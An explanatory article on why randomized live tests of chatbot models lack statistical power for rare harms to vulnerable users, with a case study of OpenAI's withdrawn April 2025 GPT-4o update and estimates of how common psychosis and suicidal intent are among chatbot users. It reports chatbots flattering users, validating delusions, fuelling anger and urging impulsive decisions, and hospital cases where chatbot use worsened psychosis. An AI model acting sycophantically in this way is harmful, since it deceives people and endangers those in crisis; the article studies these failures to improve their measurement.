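# Statistical power for rare harmful behaviors and vulnerable users in live tests of chatbot models

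## What is a live test of a chatbot model, and what is statistical power?

A live test is a randomized comparison of two versions of a chatbot model on people who are using the product for their own purposes. Software companies call this A/B testing, and they used it on web pages and search engines long before they sold chatbots. The developer gives the current model to one randomly chosen group of users and a candidate model to another, records how both groups behave for a week or more, and compares the averages. If the candidate's average is better, that counts in favor of releasing it to everyone.

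Live tests are much better at detecting changes that affect most users a little than changes that affect a few users a lot. A candidate model can answer nearly everyone slightly better but people in a suicidal crisis worse, and the test may include too few of those people for the harm to show in the result. Statistical power quantifies this weakness as the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference is real.

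### Random assignment and staged release

In the simplest design, users are randomly assigned to either the current version of the model or the new one. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes this design, drawing on experience at Microsoft. Each group and the model it receives make up one arm of the test. Holidays, news events and competitors' launches affect both arms about equally, so a consistent difference between the arms must come from the model.

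A test at Google Labs shows why both versions have to be tested at the same time. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new planning step in an AI agent that turns written requests into screen designs. Midway through, the platform replaced the model used in both arms, and server errors in the control arm fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. The planning step had nothing to do with that drop and slightly raised errors. Anyone comparing the weeks before with the weeks after would have wrongly credited the planning step with the improvement.

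The same test followed the usual procedure. Software converted each user's ID into one of 1,000 buckets, so that a returning user always landed in the same arm. Each arm held 1% of users for the first four days and 10% after that. This gradual increase, called staged release, limits how many people are affected at first if the new version is broken.

Chatbot developers work in much the same way. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues typically put 10% of traffic in each arm and read the results after a week, which they say balances engineering speed, risk and statistical power (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users after running its safety checks, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A small arm limits risk by exposing few people to a bad model, but it also limits statistical power because so few people provide little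 information.

### The metric and the average effect

A live test needs a metric, a number the developer can compute for every user. One of Meta's metrics is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with the product. The developer averages the metric over the users in each arm, and the difference between the two averages is the average effect.

Other common metrics are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users rarely rate replies. They rated about 0.6% of turns in a Google chat tool for programmers, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), and users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one reply in a thousand.

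Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe one of the few published chatbot tests that include the numbers behind the result. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to a baseline model or to one of two models trained to attract more of those hearts. Each arm covered at least a million prompts. The milder trained model raised the rate of hearts from 0.1% to 0.1097%, a relative increase of 9.7%, and the more aggressive one raised it by 28%.

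The 9.7% improvement could be due to chance, because two random groups of users will differ a little even if both get the same model. The standard error measures how much such a difference typically varies from one random draw to the next. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the measured difference gives a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. For the milder model, the interval ran from 0.0007 to 0.0187 percentage points. This narrowly excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant.

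Han and colleagues assigned users at random but computed the confidence interval as if every prompt were an independent observation. Outcomes for prompts from the same person tend to be similar, since some people give hearts more often than others, so a million prompts carry less information than a million people would. The correct interval is probably wider, and a standard error 8% larger would have made it include zero. This is why careful testers compute one number per user and analyze those numbers.

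### False alarms and missed differences

When two models perform equally well on a metric, testers may still wrongly conclude that they differ. The probability of this error is the false alarm rate. Testers conventionally set it at 5%, so they accept a difference as real only if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no true effect.

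With the usual 5% significance threshold, more than 5% of significant results can be false. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes a company where only one tested change in ten is a true improvement. With 80% power and the usual threshold, 22% of that company's statistically significant improvements are false alarms.

The opposite error is to miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size, since large differences are easier to detect than small ones. The usual standard is 80%. A test's smallest detectable difference is the smallest one it has an 80% chance of detecting.

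How many users does that take? The derivation is short. A result counts as significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would fall short and power would be 50%. For 80% of tests to clear the bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, at 2.8 in total. With n users in each arm and a metric whose variance between users is σ², the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Setting the difference δ equal to 2.8 of these and solving for n gives 15.68 σ²/δ², which testers round up to

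n = 16 σ² / δ²

For example, a developer might measure the share of replies that users rate thumbs-up, sampling one reply at random from each user so that the number of replies equals the number of users. If the share is 1%, the variance of this yes-or-no metric is p(1 − p) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. To detect a relative change of 10%, from 1% to 1.1%, δ is 0.001 and the test needs 16 × 0.0099 / 0.001² = 158,400 users per arm. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many users, because the formula divides by δ².

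The rule can also be run backwards to find the smallest change that a published test could reliably detect. With a million independent prompts per arm and a heart rate of 0.1%, that is a relative change of about 12.5%. A true gain of 9.7% is smaller and would go undetected in more than four such tests out of ten, so Meta was somewhat lucky to find it. The test of the Google design agent was even less sensitive, because users left only 6,112 ratings on more than four million screens. Thumbs-down ratings fell by 14.6% under the new version, but the interval ran from a fall of 32.8% to a rise of 3.5%. An interval that wide implies that the test could reliably detect only changes of about 26% or more, even after 54 days and 3.39 million tasks.

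Metrics that have a value for every user can detect much smaller differences. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* reports that, with a week of full traffic, the smallest detectable difference in time spent in the Teams app is 0.3%. But a precise metric doesn't help if it doesn't respond to what matters. When the Teams developers reviewed past tests in which they were confident of a real effect, time in the app had detected almost none of those effects.

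Low power also makes significant results less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a website test that reported a 337% rise in conversions, with a p-value of 0.009, from about 80 visitors per arm. By the 16-times rule, detecting a 10% change would have taken 41,642 per arm. In a test that small, only a very large observed difference can reach significance, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect. When power drops below 10%, the chance that the result has the wrong sign approaches one half. A developer who finds a significant effect in a handful of vulnerable users should therefore not trust its size, and perhaps not its direction either.

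### What an average conceals

Imagine 10,000 users, and score each one's week with the chatbot from 0 to 100. A new model raises the score of 9,993 of them by one point. It serves the other seven badly, and their scores fall by 50 points each. The average effect is

(9,993 × 1 − 7 × 50) / 10,000 = +0.96

If the seven had gained a point like everyone else, the average change would have been +1.00. For the average to fall below zero, each of the seven would have to lose more than 1,400 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

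More users would not fix this. A test on ten million people with the same mix would estimate +0.96 very precisely, and that is the correct figure for users in general. A developer who wants to know about the seven has to analyze them separately, and that comparison lacks power because it includes very few people.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a milder version of the problem at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A new ad-placement system cut the number of ads per page by 0.6% overall, but raised it by 0.3% on the pages users saw first after typing a query. A large drop on reloaded pages outweighed that increase. The researchers warn that a feature can improve the experience overall while substantially hurting one group of users.

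In a chatbot test, the badly served users may raise the average score instead of lowering it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. Conversations in which the model risked distorting the user's beliefs, for instance by validating a theory of persecution, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. If the seven users in the example are delighted to hear that they were right all along, a thumbs-up metric counts their conversations as successes.

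### Three groups of vulnerable users

Seven in 10,000 is a realistic number, because OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (false beliefs that resist evidence). Mania is abnormally raised mood and energy, in which people may sleep little and form grandiose plans. People with these conditions are one of the groups for whom the average is a poor guide.

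People in a suicidal crisis are another vulnerable group. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate potential suicidal planning or intent. Minors (users under 18) differ from both groups because age is a lasting fact about a person and is seldom the topic of the conversation. Minors also need not be rare, but exchanges in which a reply would be acceptable for an adult and is harmful because a child is reading it may be. The groups overlap, since a fifteen-year-old can also be suicidal or delusional.

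### Harmful responses and injuries

For all of these users, a developer can measure mostly the model's reply. A harmful response is a reply that breaks a written standard for the situation. OpenAI keeps detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior in sensitive conversations and grades replies against them. In one example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The approved reply takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people to contact. A reply agreeing that aircraft were to blame would be a harmful response, and a grader could tell that from the transcript alone.

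Harmful behavior by the model is distinct from harm to the user, who might ignore a terrible answer or attempt suicide after receiving a faultless one. Sharma and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%. (The second figure is not a fraction of the first, because they also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential.) They think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low. People who act on bad advice do not always return to report it, and most of those who had adopted a false belief continued to believe it.

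When a developer reports a fall in harm after a live test, it has nearly always measured the rate of harmful responses. That rate is worth knowing because the developer can change the model's responses. But it is not a count of injuries, most of which happen where the developer keeps no records.

### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

In one test on Microsoft's news site MSN, page views per user rose by 0.5%. An increase of that size would be meaningful for a business as large as MSN, but the result was not statistically significant. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more, so the lack of a significant result was very little evidence that page views had stayed the same.

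The same reasoning applies even more strongly to safety. Suppose a test estimates that a new model's replies to suicidal users break the developer's standard 10% more often than the old model's, with a confidence interval from 40% less often to 60% more often. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent both with the new model being much safer and with it failing these users 60% more often.

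Small tests routinely produce such intervals. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an early stage of one assistant's release, with about 1,300 users in each arm. The rate at which users solved their own problems rose by 5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +12, and the paper treats the estimate as only a hint of direction. This caution is right, and it does little harm when the question is whether a new feature helps, because a developer who cannot show a benefit can wait for more data.

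If the rule is to release a model unless the test shows a statistically significant harm, smaller tests are easier to pass, and a test with no affected users always passes. To support a claim of safety, the confidence interval has to exclude every worsening that the developer would consider unacceptable, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much worsening that is. Developers who do this treat the safety measure as a guardrail metric, which must not get worse regardless of how the main metric changes.

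## Why did live tests favor the GPT-4o update that was withdrawn in April 2025?

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. Users had liked the new version in a live test that OpenAI ran before the release.

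### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its explanation on May 2. The company updates a model like GPT-4o through further training, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

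OpenAI then ran the candidate through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which grade a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Nothing in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the process did not yet include their work.

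OpenAI then tested the update live on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use, and the results favored the update. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

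OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few experts' impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users in the test. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

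### What The New York Times reported

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times in November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and put a handful of them into live tests. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The reporters found that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by April 2025, though OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns".

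The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. The team had apparently named the problem, which is more specific than a feeling that something was off. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate if that discussion never became a formal objection.

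Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which had its own problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was also the default model when OpenAI tested HH, so it was probably the control. If both models flattered users, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG. A developer who always compares a candidate with the current model can end up with a large change in behavior through a series of small ones.

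The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are weak evidence about HH in particular, because it was the default for only about three days. Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his life that April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released. The count also can't be converted into a rate, because reporters looked for cases and did not sample users. The cases do show that people whom a sycophantic chatbot could seriously hurt were using ChatGPT during this period.

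### A missing metric

OpenAI concluded that its live tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy. That is true, but the signals it did have probably rewarded sycophancy. Besides earning a thumbs-up, a reply that calls a business plan brilliant may well be chosen over a more critical one in a side-by-side comparison and bring the user back the next day.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it in a live test too, even if its answers have not improved, so the test was a poor check on the training. The short horizon made it a worse one, because a user may enjoy flattery for a week but be worse off after three months of it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with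 ChatGPT change over time.

With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have had a narrower confidence interval around the same favorable result, because the test had no metric that got worse as the harm increased. Adding users helps when a test lacks statistical power, meaning that it records the right metric but from too few people. It doesn't make up for a missing metric.

Sycophancy in general was common enough for even a small test to detect. VentureBeat (2025) described ChatGPT offering uncritical praise for virtually any idea. Suppose that a grader would have marked 5% of the old model's replies as sycophantic and 10% of the new model's. (OpenAI has not published the real rates.) With one reply from each user and an average rate of 7.5%, the rule from the previous section gives

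n = 16 × 0.075 × 0.925 / 0.05² = 444

so about 450 graded replies per arm would have been enough. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI soon showed that measuring sycophancy in live tests was practical. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with GPT-5 that August, includes results from early live tests in which the company graded a random sample of replies for sycophancy. GPT-5's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI gave no sample sizes or confidence intervals, but detecting effects that large does not require a big sample.

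### Missing power

Harm to people in a crisis is harder to detect in a live test because the conversations in which it can occur are much rarer. It is also more serious, since agreeing with a delusion can be dangerous, while praising a bad business idea is mostly a nuisance. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a test arm of 100,000 people would include about 70 of them.

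In April 2025 OpenAI had no good way to find those 70. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI therefore had no metric for this group, and the test very probably lacked statistical power for it as well. The public record doesn't show whether HH treated people in crisis worse than GG did.

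By November 2025, OpenAI had a metric for how often its models gave undesired replies in sensitive situations during live tests. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports the results for the new models, but warns that such replies are so rare, and the tests so small, that the measurements "have wide error bars". Compared with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm, all with low statistical confidence. The only result reported with high confidence was an improvement in emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers.

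A similar measurement in April 2025 would probably have been just as inconclusive about people in crisis. So the test was too small to rule out that HH harmed them, but HH won because users liked it, not because the test was small.

### Warnings that counted for less than the numbers

A missing metric explains why the test favored the update, but not why OpenAI launched it, since the company had other evidence. Its written principles for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that engineers kept relying on user preferences to train updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. In March, Altman and other leaders received a burst of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT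 was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Still, the safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees objected that the study had too few participants and a weak design, and the company did not act on the suggestion for months.

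That criticism of the study was reasonable, but the live test warranted a stronger one. OpenAI wrongly treated the test results as conflicting with the expert testers' doubts. If a sycophantic model passes a test of user approval at least as easily as a good model, passing is no evidence against sycophancy. The testers had the only relevant evidence in the review, but OpenAI gave more weight to results that had no bearing on their concern.

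This was harder to judge at the time than it looks in hindsight. Expert testers probably find something slightly off in many versions that turn out to be fine. OpenAI has not said how often its testers object or how often they are right, so outsiders can't judge how much weight their objections normally deserve.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not disclosed how many users took part in the HH test, how long it lasted or how large the differences were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH brought more users back daily, but not how many more. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the smallest difference the test could have detected. OpenAI has also released no results for minors, people in distress or any other subgroup, and has not said whether anyone analyzed these groups separately.

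Some of this information may still become public. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, child safety and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its live tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Its strongest commitment was to block a launch if proxy measurements or qualitative signals indicated a problem with the model's behavior, even when live tests looked good.

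OpenAI has kept its promise about live tests at least in part, as the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 results show, but it has reported less consistently on sycophancy. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it announced the change and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The notice, which a user quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, contains no numbers. After GPT-5, OpenAI published no sycophancy score in the safety sections of its documents for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 Instant or the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, though it may still run the evaluation internally. Those documents do cover emotional reliance, a related problem.

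The commercial pressure that favored HH continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that the memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, people who were attached to it also complained that they didn't connect with its successor in the same way, partly because of added guardrails, according to Fortune (2026).

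OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because a model it held back might never become public. The models it has released offer some evidence. In May 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported no observed increase in undesired replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during live tests, and OpenAI said it would investigate why offline and live results differed. It said the same three months later, when the disagreement between offline and live results had become more serious.

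OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes that August release. In long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult, the share of replies that violated the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI again observed no increase in the live test and released the model.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's May 2025 promise, though the company has a better defense than it had for HH. The live test now measured harmful replies instead of approval, the simulated conversations were much harder than ordinary use, and the new model still scored above the versions from before June. But OpenAI published neither the number of live conversations it graded nor a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell whether the live test was large enough to rule out a threefold increase in harmful replies.

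## How common are conversations showing psychosis, suicidal intent or a user under 18?

The first section's estimates for psychosis and suicidal intent come from OpenAI, which published them on October 27, 2025, along with estimates for emotional attachment. For each of the three, OpenAI estimated the share of users who show signs of it in a given week and the share of all messages that contain such signs. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

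| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI worries about a user's attachment to the chatbot when it displaces other parts of their life, for instance when they prefer the chatbot to real relationships or neglect obligations because of it.

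For a live test, the percentages matter more than ChatGPT's worldwide totals because they determine how many affected users each arm will include. An arm of 100,000 users will include about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

OpenAI called this an initial analysis and gave no confidence intervals. Because of rounding alone, 0.07% could mean anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000 people. Detection errors probably matter more, since false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is this rare. OpenAI also warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change.

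The number of users has grown, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put it at 1.2 billion in October 2026. At the 2025 rates, 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are rough extrapolations, because the several hundred million newer users may differ from the earlier ones.

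### What the percentages count

The two suicide percentages have different definitions. The user figure (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also covers implicit signs and suicidal ideation, which can mean thinking about suicide without any plan. A person who writes that their family would be better off without them might add to the message figure but not to the user figure. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give the share of these users' messages that concern suicide. Probably well over 1.2 million users a week show some sign of suicidal thinking, but OpenAI's estimates don't include that number.

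Implicit signs can be almost impossible to recognize without the earlier conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who made up a private code of shapes and colors to talk about self-harm. Red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's automated safety classifier did not flag the messages. A count of explicit signs would also miss them.

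For psychosis and mania, OpenAI uses the same definition for users and messages, so dividing the message rate by the user rate makes more sense. If affected users send as many messages as other people, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania (0.01% / 0.07%). Because both rates are rounded, the share could be anywhere from one in fifteen to one in four, but even at the high end most of these users' messages show no such signs.

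This affects how a developer should sample replies. Suppose it grades one random reply from each of 100,000 users. About 70 of those users show possible signs of psychosis or mania at some point in the week, but only about ten of the graded replies will answer a message with such signs.

The three categories can also overlap, since a user can be both suicidal and heavily attached to the chatbot. If they did not overlap, 0.37% of users would belong to at least one, or about three million people. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 0.15%, or 1.2 million. Platformer wrote that "millions of people" each week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two categories include at least two million people only if no more than a third of each group also belongs to the other. That may be true, but OpenAI has not said how large the overlap is.

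The share of users who show suicidal signs over a year may be much higher than the weekly 0.15%. Among people who use ChatGPT every week of the year, the yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs each week, and 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if different people did. The true figure lies somewhere between, depending on how long these crises last and how often they return. For the same reason, a four-week live test could reach almost four times as many suicidal users as a one-week test, or hardly any more.

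Comparisons with surveys can easily mislead for the same reason. Platformer mentions an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This estimate does not show that ChatGPT users are much less suicidal, because it covers a whole year, does not require a plan, and includes people who would never mention such thoughts to a chatbot.

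The share of conversations also differs from the share of users. If every user has ten conversations a week and a suicidal user mentions suicide in one of them, 0.15% of users corresponds to 0.015% of conversations. The two shares would be equal only if suicidal users mentioned suicide in all ten. Many studies count conversations because researchers often can't tell which ones came from the same person, so comparing their results with OpenAI's requires this conversion.

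OpenAI's figures are also based only on text, which is not enough to diagnose psychosis. A doctor making that diagnosis interviews the patient and asks about drugs, sleep and how long the symptoms have lasted. A novelist's monologue for a deluded character might read like a psychotic user's messages, and a person in a psychotic episode who asks only for help with a spreadsheet would leave no sign of it. The figures also don't show whether chatbots cause these crises. Among 800 million people, a great many would be in crisis in any given week even if chatbots did not exist.

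With these estimates, OpenAI published only relative changes in how often ChatGPT answers these people badly, not the rates themselves. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in real conversations by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 560,000 people received one relevant reply a week, about 73,000 fewer people would receive an undesired reply each week in the first case, and about 7,300 fewer in the second. OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult test cases cannot be used as the missing rates, because the company says that error rates on those cases do not represent ordinary traffic.

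Anyone planning a live test needs to know the prevalence, which determines how many affected users the test will include, and the rate of undesired replies, which determines how many failures those users will encounter.

### Counts from other chatbots

Other researchers have counted related things in chatbot conversations and hospital records. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) counted conversations that people began because of emotional or psychological needs. Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude appeared in the first section, looked for conversations that could distort a user's sense of reality. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read conversations with Ash. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues studied the records of an American hospital in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026).

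| Study | What it counted | Unit | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | ChatGPT users, number not given | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Emotional or psychological needs | Conversations | Claude conversations | 2.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality | Conversations | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.076% |
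| Stamatis and colleagues | Suicidal or self-injury content | Conversations | 600 Ash conversations | 1.0% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Patients, over about 40 months | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |

The highest figure, 2.9%, uses the broadest definition. Asking Claude for coaching, counseling or advice on a quarrel with a sister can qualify. Most people in these conversations are not in crisis and are not attached to the chatbot in the way that worries OpenAI, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many vulnerable users a test will include. It shows roughly how many conversations a developer would have to search if it looked for vulnerable users only in emotional conversations, though a delusion can just as easily appear in a conversation about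 physics.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people based on what they wrote, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations based on what might happen to the user's beliefs, which also depends on the model's replies. If a user says their neighbors are conspiring against them and Claude responds well, OpenAI's method would probably count the user, but Sharma and colleagues' method might not count the conversation. The reverse can happen when a model encourages a false belief in someone who shows no sign of mental illness.

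In a live test, if a better model produces fewer conversations that could distort beliefs, the arms will differ in the number of such conversations even though they contain equally many vulnerable people. A developer can therefore use that number as an outcome, but having such a conversation is a poor criterion for choosing which users to compare. To choose them, the developer needs a definition that does not depend on how the model replied, such as one based on what users wrote before the test began.

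The Ash figure mostly reflects who uses the product. People come to a mental health chatbot because they are struggling, so suicidal thoughts should come up more often than among people who want a recipe or a cover letter. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Their audit mainly checked whether the chatbot offered crisis resources when it should. To estimate prevalence, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the automated system's labels and found suicidal or self-injury content in six.

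With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%. As a rough check, the rest of the audit gives a similar range. Across all 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed such content in 80 that Ash's own classifier had missed. The classifier had flagged another 456, which the clinicians did not review. Assuming that the first automated screening missed nothing, the share is between 0.4%, if all 456 were false alarms, and 2.7%, if all were correct.

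Suicidal conversations are surely more common on Ash than on ChatGPT, but the size of the difference is unknown. The reported rates are 1.0% for Ash and 0.15% for ChatGPT, a ratio of about seven, and two differences in method distort that ratio in opposite directions. Stamatis and colleagues counted conversations, while OpenAI counted weekly users, and the share of Ash users who raise the subject at some point in a week is probably higher than 1.0%. However, the Ash category also includes self-injury without any wish to die, and OpenAI's narrower definition would exclude many of those cases.

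None of these percentages covers Google's Gemini, Meta AI or Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. Applying OpenAI's rates to them would be risky. A companion app may attract more lonely people than a general assistant, and an assistant inside a search engine or messaging app may have many users who ask one factual question a week and reveal nothing about themselves.

### Psychosis in hospital records

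Bergson and colleagues started with patients instead of conversations. They searched clinical notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, dated December 2022 to April 2026, for words related to AI. They then read the matching notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

That left 73 patients. In 28 cases, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened the patient's psychosis. Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as searching for recipes. Including the patients with delusions involving AI would have doubled the result from 0.013% to 0.026%.

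In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In only three had it apparently set off symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. If so, a developer who asked users whether they had ever been diagnosed with psychosis would miss most of the people at risk.

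Bergson and colleagues mistakenly describe their 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's estimates. Their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages and its 0.07% is a share of users active in a single week. If all 215,712 patients had used ChatGPT and had shown possible signs of psychosis or mania at the same weekly rate as its users overall, about 150 would have done so in one week, compared with the 28 cases found in the whole study. Bergson and colleagues also call their figure conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but the denominator includes everyone who received mental health care. The share would be higher among patients with psychosis.

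Twenty-eight is probably an undercount, because a case appears in the records only if the patient mentions the chatbot, the clinician writes it down, and the note contains one of the search terms. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the theory that a sycophantic model did more damage, but chatbot use also grew quickly in those two years, and press coverage probably prompted more clinicians to ask about it. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish a cause.

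Hospital records can also reveal other harms. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes an earlier review covering nearly 54,000 patients. The review found mainly worsened delusions, but also possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Bergson and colleagues would have missed any such case in a patient without a psychotic disorder.

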